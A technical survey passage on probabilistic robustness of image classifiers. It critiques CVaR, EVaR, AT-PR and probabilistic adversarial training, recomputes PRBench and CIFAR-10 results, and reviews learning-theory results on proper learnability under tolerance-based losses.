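Robey and colleagues also noticed that larger values of ρ tended to give higher ProbAcc, and they suspected that training was unstable at small values. They chose the training ρ by cross-validation from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but don't report which values were selected. A fraction of perturbations can't exceed 1, and when ρ does, the CVaR formula has no minimum. Its slope in α is always at least 1 − 1/ρ, which is positive, so α keeps falling. Once α is below every loss, the update to θ follows the average gradient over all M perturbations, divided by ρ. For ρ = 2, 3 or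 4, the algorithm therefore becomes training on random noise with a lower learning rate.

Training with a ρ that differs from the tolerance in the final claim isn't necessarily harmful. Near a flat boundary, a tolerance of 0.05 requires a margin of 1.64 standard deviations of the noise in the score, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires 2.33. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even after the label is correct, so training on fairly common perturbations can also protect against rarer ones.

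### Random noise and the repaired loss

The simplest alternative is to add one random perturbation to each training image and minimize the loss on the perturbed images. Over many draws, this minimizes the mean loss under noise, which is CVaR at ρ = 1. This method needs no cutoff, and in the PRBench experiment it took 3 seconds per pass, the same as ordinary training.

Bungert and colleagues' repaired loss also counts errors on the unperturbed image. For training, they replace the ρ-essential supremum in it with CVaR:

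max{ ℓ(h(x), y), CVaR of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) }

Their algorithm updates the cutoff α in the same way, then estimates CVaR as α plus the total excess divided by ρM. If this estimate is above the loss on the unperturbed image, the algorithm updates θ using the gradient from the noisy copies; otherwise, it uses the gradient from the unperturbed image. The only extra computation is one more evaluation per image.

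The repair can fail when α is too large. If α is above every sampled loss, the CVaR estimate equals α. If α is also above the loss on the unperturbed image, the algorithm uses the noisy copies, whose excess losses are all zero, so an image that the network currently misclassifies can contribute nothing to the update. After training on the repaired loss, Bungert and colleagues still found misclassified images whose neighbors were mostly classified correctly. They attribute this to sampling error, but an overly large α may also contribute.

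### Entropic value at risk

PRASS, a 2024 method, replaces CVaR with the entropic value at risk (EVaR), according to the description by Zhang and colleagues in PRBench. The standard definition is

EVaR = min over t > 0 of (1/t) · ln( E_δ∼r[ exp(t · ℓ(h(x + δ), y)) ] / ρ )

For a fixed t, the expression minimized in entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is the soft maximum of the losses plus ln(1/ρ)/t. In EVaR, ρ determines t, which avoids Robey and colleagues' objection that t is hard to interpret.

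EVaR is at least as large as CVaR and never exceeds the largest loss. For the ten losses at ρ = 0.2, it is about 5.38, compared with a CVaR of 4.25 and a maximum of 6.10. Every perturbation contributes to its gradient, including those whose losses fall outside the worst fraction. But EVaR doesn't solve the problem of small samples, because if ρM is at most 1, the EVaR of the sample is again the largest loss.

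### Looking for the widest region of errors

AT-PR, a 2025 method, keeps the min-max form of adversarial training but selects a different adversarial example. PGD climbs towards the highest loss, which may be on a narrow peak that random noise almost never hits. AT-PR instead looks for the widest region of errors:

1. Run PGD from several starting points to collect adversarial examples.
2. Around each one, search for the decision boundary to estimate the radius k of the largest ball that contains only errors.
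3. Train the network on the example with the largest k.

Suppose an image has two regions of errors. One has a maximum loss of 6 and covers 0.01% of the perturbation set, while the other has a maximum loss of 2 and covers 5%. Ordinary adversarial training trains on the narrow region because its loss is higher, although removing the wide one would reduce q 500 times as much. Zhao explains that training on an example inside the wide region should also lower the loss at its neighbors, and so reduce the share of errors.

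The method doesn't use ρ, and k is a rather indirect measure of q. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a ball with 90% of the radius of the perturbation set has about 10^-141 of its volume. Nearly all the errors that random noise causes are therefore outside the ball that AT-PR measures. The radius may still be a useful guide to how far a region of errors extends, but a larger k doesn't guarantee a larger share of errors. The search is also slow, taking 160 seconds per pass in PRBench.

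### Probabilistic adversarial training

The newest method, from September 2026, is probabilistic adversarial training (PAT). In the paper of that name, Zhang and colleagues start with two probability distributions over images x′:

- The distance distribution p_dis favors images close to the original x. Its density is proportional to exp(−c₁ · ‖x′ − x‖²).
- The victim distribution p_vic favors images on which the network has a high loss for the correct label. Its density is proportional to exp(c₂ · ℓ(x′)).

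Adversarial examples are in the overlap, since they are close to x and have a high loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore want to push the two distributions apart. They measure the separation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p_dis/p_vic) under p_dis, and prove that

q ≤ ( ln Z − H − KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) ) / γ

Here q is the error probability under p_dis. Z is the constant that makes the density of p_vic integrate to 1, H is the entropy of p_dis (the average of −ln p_dis), and γ is the smallest value of c₂ · ℓ over all errors. Since H and γ look like constants, the network is trained to increase KL − ln Z.

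#### The bound is Markov's inequality

This bound is much simpler than it looks. By definition, ln p_vic = c₂ · ℓ − ln Z, so the divergence is

KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) = −H − c₂ · E[ℓ] + ln Z

where the average is over p_dis. Substituting this into the numerator cancels H and ln Z and leaves c₂ · E[ℓ], as an appendix to the paper also shows. The denominator is c₂ · ℓ_min, where ℓ_min is the smallest loss at any error. The c₂ cancels too:

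q ≤ E[ℓ] / ℓ_min

This is Markov's inequality applied to the loss. The same inequality links ProbAcc to the average of q. For cross-entropy, ℓ_min is at least ln 2, so an average loss of 0.07 under the noise guarantees that q is at most about 10%.

Increasing KL − ln Z is thus the same as reducing the average loss under noise, which training on random noise already does. The theorem supports training on noise but gives no particular reason to use adversarial examples. It is also weak for small tolerances. Using it to prove that 99% of inputs meet ρ = 0.01 would require an average loss below about 0.00007 over all inputs and perturbations.

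#### What the weights do

PAT trains on adversarial examples sampled from the product of p_dis and p_vic. Relative to plain noise, this product changes a perturbation's probability by a factor proportional to exp(c₂ · ℓ). To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues weight each example's gradient by exp(−c₂ · ℓ). If two perturbations are equally likely under plain noise but the product makes the higher-loss one nine times as likely as the other, the higher-loss one gets a ninth of the other's weight. With enough samples per image, the corrected gradient converges to the average gradient under plain noise, so the full method would amount to training on plain noise with more computation.

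The practical version instead generates one adversarial example per image and normalizes the weights across a batch of 256 different images. With the full weights, the easiest images would dominate the batch, so Zhang and colleagues replace c₂ = 0.42 with β = 0.001 in the weights. An image with a loss of 10 then gets 99% of the weight of an image with zero loss, instead of 1.5%, so PAT is in effect adversarial training with almost equal weights.

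The sampler doesn't match the theory either. Langevin dynamics, the method it uses, alternates gradient steps with random noise. At the published step size of 0.3, sampling from the intended distribution would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77, but the published value is 0.001. With so little noise, the sampler behaves like an optimizer. It settles roughly where the pull of the loss balances the distance penalty:

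x′ − x = ( c₂ / (2c₁) ) · ∇ℓ = 0.7 · ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the image. PAT therefore trains on an attack whose size depends on the gradient, with no fixed radius.

The noise in the theory is also much larger than the perturbations in the experiments. With c₁ = 0.3, changing one of an image's 3,072 color values from 0 to 1, its full range, reduces the density by only 26%. A true sample from p_dis would look like static, with hardly any trace of the photograph. A bound on errors under that noise therefore gives almost no information about errors under the perturbations in the experiments.

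#### Results

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a larger network, WRN-50-2, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). They measured average probabilistic robustness at noise scales of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20, with 100 perturbations per image. PAT had the highest score in all 16 combinations, by between 0.12 and 3.54 percentage points over the best competing method. The table shows two of the four settings, with all values in percent:

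| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| AT-PR | 80.33 | 40.58 | 95.25 | 78.22 |
| PAT without weights | 82.96 | 32.15 | 94.86 | 79.81 |
| PAT | 82.44 | 32.53 | 95.53 | 80.62 |
| WRN-50-2, CIFAR-100: PGD | 49.55 | 24.04 | 92.06 | 58.99 |
| AT-PR | 48.47 | 22.02 | 92.11 | 61.58 |
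| PAT without weights | 50.17 | 16.92 | 91.65 | 63.98 |
| PAT | 49.95 | 17.26 | 92.28 | 67.12 |

The gains under heavy noise come with a loss of adversarial accuracy, which was 32.53% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.80% for PGD training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the weights, which reduce the influence of extreme examples. But PAT without weights has almost the same adversarial accuracy and most of the gain at a noise scale of 0.20. A likelier cause seems to be that the attack has no fixed radius, whereas the competing methods trained on perturbations of at most 8/255 (0.031).

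Zhang and colleagues also credit the weights with the improvement from 63.98% to 67.12% on CIFAR-100. Weights that differ by about 1% seem unlikely to have such a large effect. For the ResNet-18 on the same dataset, removing the weights changed the score from 59.78% to 59.83%. Adding similar weights to single-step adversarial training of WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-10 raised its accuracy under PGD from 0% to 42.63%, but single-step training collapses suddenly in some runs, so that jump probably reflects luck. The results have no error bars, and ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the weights' apparent benefit.

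The noise scores are so far above the clean accuracies that they must cover only correctly classified images. Multiplying each score by the clean accuracy, as with PRBench, puts clean logit pairing ahead of PAT in all four settings at noise scales of 0.10 and 0.12, but PAT remains the best in all four at 0.20. Clean logit pairing is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images.

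PAT takes 100 sampling steps per batch and about seven minutes per pass on one high-end GPU, or nearly 12 hours for 100 passes. The comparison doesn't include networks trained on random noise at scales of 0.10 to 0.20. These would be the most informative baseline, because training on noise directly minimizes the average loss that appears in PAT's bound and takes about as much compute as ordinary training.

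## What comparisons of trained classifiers show

In 2022, Robey and colleagues compared their CVaR method, which they call probabilistically robust learning, with nine other ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used ε = 8/255, uniform noise and 100 samples per image, and counted all test images in ProbAcc. The table shows results for five of the ten methods, in percent. DALE is an earlier form of adversarial training by some of the same researchers.

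| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 1.25 | 86.35 | 84.20 | 79.17 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 1.08 | 86.35 | 84.15 | 79.19 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 47.07 | 83.18 | 82.90 | 82.32 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 50.02 | 83.77 | 83.53 | 82.90 |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82 | 0.71 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 88.55 |

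The new method had the highest ProbAcc at all three tolerances and lost only about half a percentage point of clean accuracy. It gave almost no protection against an attacker, since PGD caused errors on more than 99% of the test images.

In the paper's table, the lead at ρ = 0.01 is 5.65 percentage points over DALE, the best baseline, and 6.23 points over PGD training. The paper's text claims a lead of more than six points over every baseline, which may come from the PGD figure.

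As ρ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the lead of Robey and colleagues' method over standard training grows from 5.10 points to 9.38, but its lead over DALE shrinks from 7.68 to 5.65. The DALE comparison therefore conflicts with their statement that the lead grows as ρ falls, and with their conclusion that the method is particularly effective for strict requirements. Between those two tolerances, each adversarially trained network loses less than one point of ProbAcc, while the new method loses 2.90. If this trend continued, adversarial training would overtake the new method at some smaller ρ, though 100 samples per image are too few to check.

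The new method's lead was smaller on the other two datasets. On SVHN, its ProbAcc(0.01) was 91.74%, 1.82 points above training on random noise. On MNIST, it was 98.54%, only 0.20 points above PGD training, or 20 images out of 10,000. The PGD-trained network also kept 94.45% accuracy under attack, compared with 26.03% for the new method. Its clean accuracy was only 0.16 points lower, so on MNIST there was hardly any trade-off between accuracy and robustness for a tolerance to reduce.

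### The same code, run again

Bungert and colleagues used the same code for their CIFAR-10 runs. The table sets the results for their repaired loss beside those for the original method, in percent:

| ρ during training | Accuracy under PGD, original | Accuracy under PGD, repaired | ProbAcc(0.01), original | ProbAcc(0.01), repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 69.96 | 68.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 78.28 | 78.81 |
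| 0.3 | 7.20 | 11.80 | 80.87 | 80.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.93 | 81.57 | 81.21 |

The best ProbAcc(0.01) for the original method is about seven points below the 2022 figure. It is also slightly below the 2022 results for PGD training and DALE, but above standard training. The repair changes ProbAcc(0.01) by at most 1.16 points, raising it in two cases and lowering it in two, so it seems to make little difference.

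Robey and colleagues chose ρ by cross-validation from values up to 4, while Bungert and colleagues stopped at 0.5 and selected models by clean validation accuracy, which may favor networks that do worse in noise. Since ProbAcc was still rising at ρ = 0.5, a larger ρ could account for part of the seven-point difference. But above ρ = 1 the algorithm is just noise training, so any gain there would not come from tolerating errors.

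The rerun shows that the method's result depends heavily on its setup. It doesn't show that adversarial training is better, because Bungert and colleagues did not retrain the baselines and refer readers to the 2022 paper for them.

It also casts doubt on Robey and colleagues' 2022 claim that lowering ρ raises adversarial accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, moving the method smoothly from the average case towards the worst case. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy did fall with ρ in the rerun, but accuracy under PGD peaked at ρ = 0.3 and was almost zero at the two smallest values. The MNIST results fit the claim better because the original method's accuracy under PGD rose from 1.68% at ρ = 0.5 to 3.02%, 8.94% and finally 10.76% at ρ = 0.01. Even the last figure is far below the 94.45% reported for PGD training in 2022.

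### The PRBench comparison

PRBench is much larger. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models with 13 methods, using seven datasets and ten architectures. Their ProbAcc covers only correctly classified images. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, in percent except for the last column:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD attack | C&W attack | ProbAcc(0.01), correct images only | Seconds per pass |
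|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 89.82 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 94.90 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 33.45 | 0.00 | 92.56 | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 46.53 | 47.39 | 98.24 | 160 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 48.43 | 47.06 | 98.14 | 27 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 49.46 | 49.18 | 98.01 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 53.15 | 50.84 | 98.22 | 25 |
| MART | 82.26 | 53.84 | 49.63 | 98.04 | 22 |
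| CLP | 81.47 | 53.34 | 51.05 | 97.88 | 36 |
| ALP | 73.98 | 54.08 | 50.72 | 97.85 | 36 |

The last six methods are forms of adversarial training. They differ in the loss that guides the attack or the loss the network minimizes. AT-PR also trains on PGD examples.

The main finding is that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness as a by-product. Among correctly classified images, the share that fails at ρ = 0.01 drops from about 10% with standard training to about 2% with adversarial training, even though attacks still succeed on roughly half of all test images. This is possible because random noise changes a network's scores much less than an attack of the same maximum size does. The reverse doesn't hold, since the network trained on uniform noise has almost no accuracy under attack, although it is probabilistically robust on 94.90% of the images it classifies correctly.

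The same thing happens under stronger noise. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on probabilistic adversarial training, a ResNet-18 with standard training averaged 49.82% correct labels at a noise scale of 0.10, while one trained with PGD averaged 95.26%.

The differences among the adversarially trained networks are too small to rank them by ProbAcc. Their scores range from 97.85% to 98.24%, and each has a sampling error of about 0.15 points, not counting variation between training runs.

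#### A misleading PGD result

A classifier trained with CVaR has an accuracy of 33.45% under PGD but 0% under C&W. C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, works on the gap between the score of the correct label and the highest score of a wrong one. Both attacks use the same radius, so PGD often misses errors that exist within it. This can happen when the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat around an image and gives PGD no useful direction.

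The 2022 paper and the rerun tested their CVaR-trained networks only with PGD. The peak of 7.20% at ρ = 0.3 and the 11.80% with the repaired loss may therefore have the same cause and be no evidence of real resistance to attack. A test with C&W would probably show whether this is the case.

#### Training time

Over PRBench's 100 training passes on CIFAR-10, standard training and noise training each take about five minutes, PGD training takes 50 minutes, CVaR takes 1.7 hours and AT-PR takes 4.4 hours. AT-PR gains 2.5 points of clean accuracy over PGD training, but KL-PGD gains 3.7 points and is slightly faster than PGD. KL-PGD finds the perturbation that most changes the network's predicted probabilities, then trains on it with ordinary cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues added it only as a diagnostic, to separate the effect of the attack's loss from that of the training loss.

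### Counting every test image

Multiplying each PRBench score by the network's clean accuracy counts its mistakes on clean images as failures:

| Training | Correct images only | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| KL-PGD | 98.1% | 85.9% |
| Standard | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| AT-PR | 98.2% | 84.8% |
| CVaR | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| TRADES | 98.2% | 81.9% |
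| MART | 98.0% | 80.6% |
| CLP | 97.9% | 79.7% |
| ALP | 97.9% | 72.4% |

This largely reverses the order. Standard training moves from last place to third, and PGD training falls below both standard and noise training. Even with a perfect ProbAcc, the PGD-trained network would still rank below both, because it labels only 83.83% of the clean images correctly.

The products are approximate, since ProbAcc comes from 100 draws per image and one training run. They also leave out misclassified images whose noisy copies nearly all get the right label, which Robey and colleagues count as successes. Including these images is very unlikely to restore the original order. The PGD-trained network would match the noise-trained one only if about 45% of the images it misclassifies were of this kind, and Bungert and colleagues found few such images in the networks they examined.

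The score over correctly classified images is the one needed to judge whether noise will change a label already known to be correct, but choosing a network for new images requires the score over all images. The first score is also awkward for comparing networks, because each network is scored on a different set of images. The standard network's score covers about 1,100 more images than the PGD-trained network's, and these extra images are probably harder than average.

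The result isn't peculiar to ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues also report CIFAR-10 results for five vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and which they started from pre-trained weights. The same calculation at ρ = 0.01 gives:

| Network | Standard | Uniform noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 88.5% | 91.6% | 76.4% |
| DeiT-Small | 92.2% | 93.5% | 84.7% |
| ViT-Small | 89.1% | 90.4% | 81.1% |
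| ViT-Base | 93.0% | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| ViT-Large | 94.9% | 96.0% | 86.5% |

Noise training ranks first and PGD training last in every row. KL-PGD narrowly beats standard training on ResNet-18 but trails standard training on all five transformers. The time difference is also larger in absolute terms. One pass with ViT-Large takes 82 seconds with noise training and 950 seconds with PGD training.

#### Do the two comparisons disagree?

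The 2022 paper found that its own method, probabilistically robust learning, beat adversarial training, while PRBench found the opposite. Much of the disagreement arises because only PRBench measures robustness relative to clean accuracy. Dividing the 2022 figures by clean accuracy gives roughly 94.4% for probabilistically robust learning, 97.7% for DALE and 97.6% for PGD training, so adversarial training would have scored higher in that paper too.

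Some disagreement remains after putting both on the same footing:

| Training | ProbAcc(0.01), Robey and colleagues | Clean accuracy × ProbAcc(0.01), Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 79.2% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 88.6% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 82.3% | 82.2% |

PGD training gives almost the same result in both comparisons, but the results for the other three methods differ by 5 to 10 points. PRBench uses the stricter measure, so the definitions can't explain why standard and noise training do better there. Differences in the training schedule might explain it, because networks with many images close to the tolerance should be more sensitive to such details.

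The noise row matters most because the 2022 noise baseline looks unusually weak. Adding random noise to the training images changed ProbAcc(0.01) by only 0.02 points in 2022, but in PRBench it raised the share of all images that pass by about four points. A large part of the new method's lead over the 2022 baseline may therefore reflect that weakness.

The winning 2022 network also performs much like PRBench's noise-trained one. Their clean accuracies are 93.82% and 94.17%, their shares of passing images are 88.6% and 89.4%, and both have almost no accuracy under PGD. The two methods were nearly the same if cross-validation selected a ρ of 1 or more in 2022, but this is a guess, because Robey and colleagues don't report the selected value and PRBench lists CVaR's sample count but not its ρ. Until someone runs both methods with the same schedule and reports every ρ, noise training seems like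 the baseline that other methods should beat, especially since it takes no more compute than standard training.

#### Where adversarial training still wins

All these figures use noise of about the same size as in training. With stronger noise, the networks trained without PGD are too unstable for their higher clean accuracy to compensate. At a radius of 0.12, nearly four times the training radius, the product of clean accuracy and average probabilistic robustness is 79.5% for PGD training, 66.4% for training with uniform noise and 44.6% for standard training.

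Even there, the comparison with noise training isn't quite fair, because nobody trained those networks on noise of that size. PRBench's network trained on Gaussian noise, which was somewhat stronger than the uniform noise, ties with PGD at 79.6%. KL-PGD is the best of the ten methods in the main table, at 82.9%. The case for adversarial training is much clearer if the application might also face an attacker, since noise training gives no protection against one.

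Zhang and colleagues propose the "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target probabilistic robustness, because strong adversarial training already improves it so much. The recomputed figures support this only when the noise is strong or attacks are possible. When the noise is weak and there is no attacker, the best method in their table is the simplest of those separate methods.

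Zhang and colleagues also support their conclusion with a composite score, in which adversarial training ranks highest. The score combines clean accuracy, robustness, train-test gaps and training time, after rescaling each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. This makes small differences count as much as large ones. In the ResNet-18 results, ProbAcc(0.05) has a range of 5.3 points and clean accuracy a range of 20.9, so after rescaling, one point of ProbAcc(0.05) would count as much as about four points of clean accuracy. They do say that the right weights depend on the task, and they show results for several choices.

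### Medical images

The 2026 study *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* applies the PRBench protocol to PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, with 7,180 of them for testing. The perturbations are corruptions that a clinic might see, such as poor focus, motion blur and changes in brightness or staining, instead of independent noise in each pixel.

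A ResNet-18 labelled 90.68% of the clean images correctly. Some of the average robustness scores for it and a ResNet-50 were:

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |
| Brightness, two directions | 62.84% and 76.83% | 67.91% and 77.03% |

If these scores exclude misclassified images, as the PRBench protocol specifies, the ResNet-18 gets both the clean image and its blurred copy right in only about 36% of cases.

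The study concludes that higher accuracy on clean images doesn't necessarily bring better robustness, because the ResNet-50 is more accurate on those images but not consistently more robust. The saturation scores are weak evidence for this, since a difference of 0.14 points could easily be chance. Motion blur is a better example, since the ResNet-50 has almost no advantage there.

The study doesn't compare training methods, so it neither confirms nor contradicts PRBench's ranking. Motion blur leaves far more room for improvement than weak pixel noise does, but a method that performs best under pixel noise may not be the best under motion blur.

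## How much data learning requires

A classifier that meets the tolerance on its training examples may not meet it on new ones. Learning theory studies how many examples are enough to prevent this. A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers a learner may choose from, such as all linear classifiers or all settings of one network's weights. The sample complexity of the class is the smallest number n of training examples with which some learning rule can get within τ of the lowest risk in the class, with probability at least 1 − α, for any data distribution. If no finite n is enough, the class is not learnable.

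For the ordinary 0-1 loss with two labels, the amount of data needed depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a classifier for every possible way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, classifiers that give label 1 to every number above some cutoff and 0 to the rest can label a single number either way. But they can't give label 1 to the smaller of two numbers and label 0 to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. A class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, in which case minimizing the training error works with n of order (VC dimension + ln(1/α))/τ².

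A learner is proper if it always returns a classifier from the given class. Training a single network is proper, since the result is another setting of the same weights. A majority vote over several networks is usually improper, because the class may not contain a single network that gives the same labels.

### Learning against an attacker

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension does not suffice for proper learning against an attacker. They constructed a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly with any amount of data, even when the class contains a classifier with zero adversarial risk. An attacker needs only one wrong point in each perturbation set, and the classifiers in a class can have such points in a huge number of patterns without making the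 class any better at fitting ordinary labels.

Improper learners avoid this problem. Montasser and colleagues proved that training robust classifiers on small subsets of the data and combining them by majority vote works for every class with a finite VC dimension. The amount of data their guarantee requires can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, but for linear classifiers it grows roughly with its square.

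### A class for which the tolerance helps

Robey and colleagues argue that a tolerance reduces the amount of data needed. Their Proposition 4.2 says that for any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is a hypothesis class for which the number of examples needed to estimate the lowest risk to within τ is of order

- log₂(1/ρ₀) / τ² when ρ = 0
- 1/τ² when ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, the same as for ordinary learning.

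The construction uses m inputs, called centers, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Here m is log₂(1/ρ₀) rounded up, plus one. The class has one classifier for each string of m bits. For each bit i that is 1, the classifier gives label 0 to a private region near center i that no other classifier uses. It gives label 1 everywhere else. Each private region takes up at most a fraction ρ₀/m of center i's perturbation set.

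Suppose the correct label at every center is 1. At ρ = 0, an error on any private region counts as a failure, so for every subset of the centers, the class contains a classifier that fails at exactly those centers. Once ρ reaches ρ₀, errors on the private regions fall within the tolerance, so every classifier passes at every center.

The saving is small. For ρ₀ = 0.01, m is 8, and for ρ₀ = 10^-6, it is 21. For m to reach 1,000, ρ₀ would have to be about 10^-301. The difference is between log₂(1/ρ₀) and a constant, so it is strange that the paper's conclusion calls the sample complexity "exponentially lower" than that of adversarial training.

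The example is also rather degenerate, because at the tolerances where the proposition shows a benefit, all the classifiers have the same threshold loss on every input. A learner could therefore pick one without any data, and needs the 1/τ² examples only to estimate the risk.

The proposition covers only one specially built class for each ρ₀. The paper's list of contributions omits this restriction and states that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary training, which is false in general.

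### A class for which it doesn't

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) gave the counterexample in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*. They proved that for every ρ with 0 ≤ ρ < 1, there is a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the threshold loss. The class is contrived, but the perturbations are ordinary uniform noise in an ℓp ball.

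Besides the private regions, their construction places a shared region near each center. The shared region makes up a fraction ρ of the perturbation set, and every classifier labels it wrongly. This uses up the whole tolerance, so a private region of any size is enough to make a classifier fail.

A small version has three centers, ρ = 0.01 and private regions of size 0.001. The correct label is 1 at every center, and the table shows the local error probability q.

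| Classifier | Center 1 | Center 2 | Center 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

Each classifier fails at exactly one center. Suppose the data come from only two of the three centers, in equal proportions, and the learner sees one example, from center 1. It can rule out A but cannot tell whether B or C is better. If the other center in the data is center 2, B has a risk of 1/2 and C has zero risk. If it is center 3, the reverse is true. A learner that guesses between B and C has an average risk of 1/4, even though one of them has zero risk.

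The same problem needs more centers when the learner has more data. For m examples, Raman and colleagues use 3m centers and keep only the classifiers that fail at exactly m of them. They spread the data evenly over 2m centers, so at least one classifier passes at all 2m. The examples cover at most half of these centers, and the learner has no information about which other centers are in the data. For some choice of the 2m centers, the learner's average risk is at least 1/4. Since the risk can't exceed 1, it is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

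Each class so far works only against learners with a particular amount of data. The last step combines the classes for every m into one infinite class, with a separate group of centers for each m. The proof adds enough errors to each classifier that it fails at every center outside its own group, which stops a learner from using classifiers built for another group. As a result, no finite number of examples is enough for every data distribution.

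The VC dimension stays at 1 because the private regions don't overlap. In the small version, two points in the same classifier's private regions always get the same label as each other, and two points in different classifiers' private regions can never both get label 0. Every classifier labels the shared regions the same way. So the class can't label any pair of points in all four ways.

### How both results can be true

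The two results don't contradict each other, because each proves only that some class exists. Robey and colleagues chose private regions that fit within the tolerance, while Raman and colleagues used up the tolerance first so that the private regions would exceed it.

The hard class is also hard only for a narrow range of tolerances. In the table, all three classifiers pass everywhere at ρ = 0.012 and fail everywhere at ρ = 0.009. The choice between them matters only for tolerances from 0.010 up to just below 0.011. A real network seems unlikely to have error fractions this close to the tolerance at most of its inputs, but neither theorem rules it out.

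An improper learner can solve the small example by taking a majority vote of the three classifiers. Only one of them is wrong at any point in a private region, so the vote is wrong only in the shared regions. Its q is exactly 0.010 at every center, which passes.

The impossibility result also requires infinitely many perturbations. Raman and colleagues show that if there are at most K, minimizing the training error under the threshold loss works, with an amount of data proportional to the VC dimension times ln K. Digital images meet this condition. At ε = 8/255, a CIFAR-10 image has at most 17^3072 possible perturbations, so ln K is about 8,700. This factor is large but doesn't depend on ρ.

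### A loss that changes gradually

One way to make proper learning possible with infinitely many perturbations is to replace the threshold loss with a loss that can't jump. Raman and colleagues prove that minimizing the training error works for any loss that is a Lipschitz function of q, meaning that a change in q changes the loss by at most L times as much. The number of examples needed is of order

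( VC dimension × L² × ln(L/τ) + ln(1/α) ) / τ²

The capped loss, min(q/ρ, 1), has L = 1/ρ, so it qualifies for every positive ρ. The threshold loss has no finite L because of its jump.

The proof bounds how well a class can fit random labels. Applying one fixed perturbation to every input doesn't make random labels easier to fit, because the perturbed inputs are another set of inputs, and the VC dimension limits how well the class can fit random labels on any such set. Averaging over perturbations doesn't make it easier either. Converting the average into a loss increases the capacity to fit random labels by at most a factor of L.

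For the three classifiers in the table, the capped loss at ρ = 0.01 is 1 at every center, because q is never below 0.01. All three are equally good under this loss, so a learner may return any of them. The theorem guarantees a capped risk close to the lowest possible, which here is 1, even though some classifier has zero threshold risk on the data. Changing the loss makes learning possible partly because the new loss no longer depends on the distinction that was impossible to learn.

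Learning with losses of this kind doesn't always require a finite VC dimension. Raman and colleagues give an example in which classifiers label a number x by the sign of sin(ωx), for any ω, and the perturbation multiplies x by a random factor between −1 and 1. This class has an infinite VC dimension, but learning is easy because the classifiers all do equally badly. Opposite factors give opposite labels, so every classifier is wrong on half the perturbations when ω and x are nonzero.

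### Comparing with a stricter tolerance

The other solution keeps the threshold loss but makes the comparison easier. The learner's classifier is judged at tolerance ρ, while the standard it has to match is the lowest risk in the class at a stricter tolerance ρ*. Raman and colleagues prove that minimizing the training risk at ρ* is then enough, with a number of examples of order

( VC dimension × ln( 1/((ρ − ρ*) τ) ) / (ρ − ρ*)² + ln(1/α) ) / τ²

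The proof uses a ramp loss, which is 0 up to q = ρ*, rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at q = ρ. The ramp is never below the threshold loss at ρ and never above the threshold loss at ρ*. Because it rises gradually, its average on the training set is close to its average on new data for every classifier in the class at once. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The learner's true risk at ρ is at most its true ramp risk.
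2. With enough data, its true ramp risk is at most its training ramp risk plus τ/2.
3. Its training ramp risk is at most its training risk at ρ*, which is the lowest in the class.
4. That is at most the training risk at ρ* of the best classifier, which is within τ/2 of that classifier's true risk.

The ramp appears only in the proof, so the learner never has to compute it.

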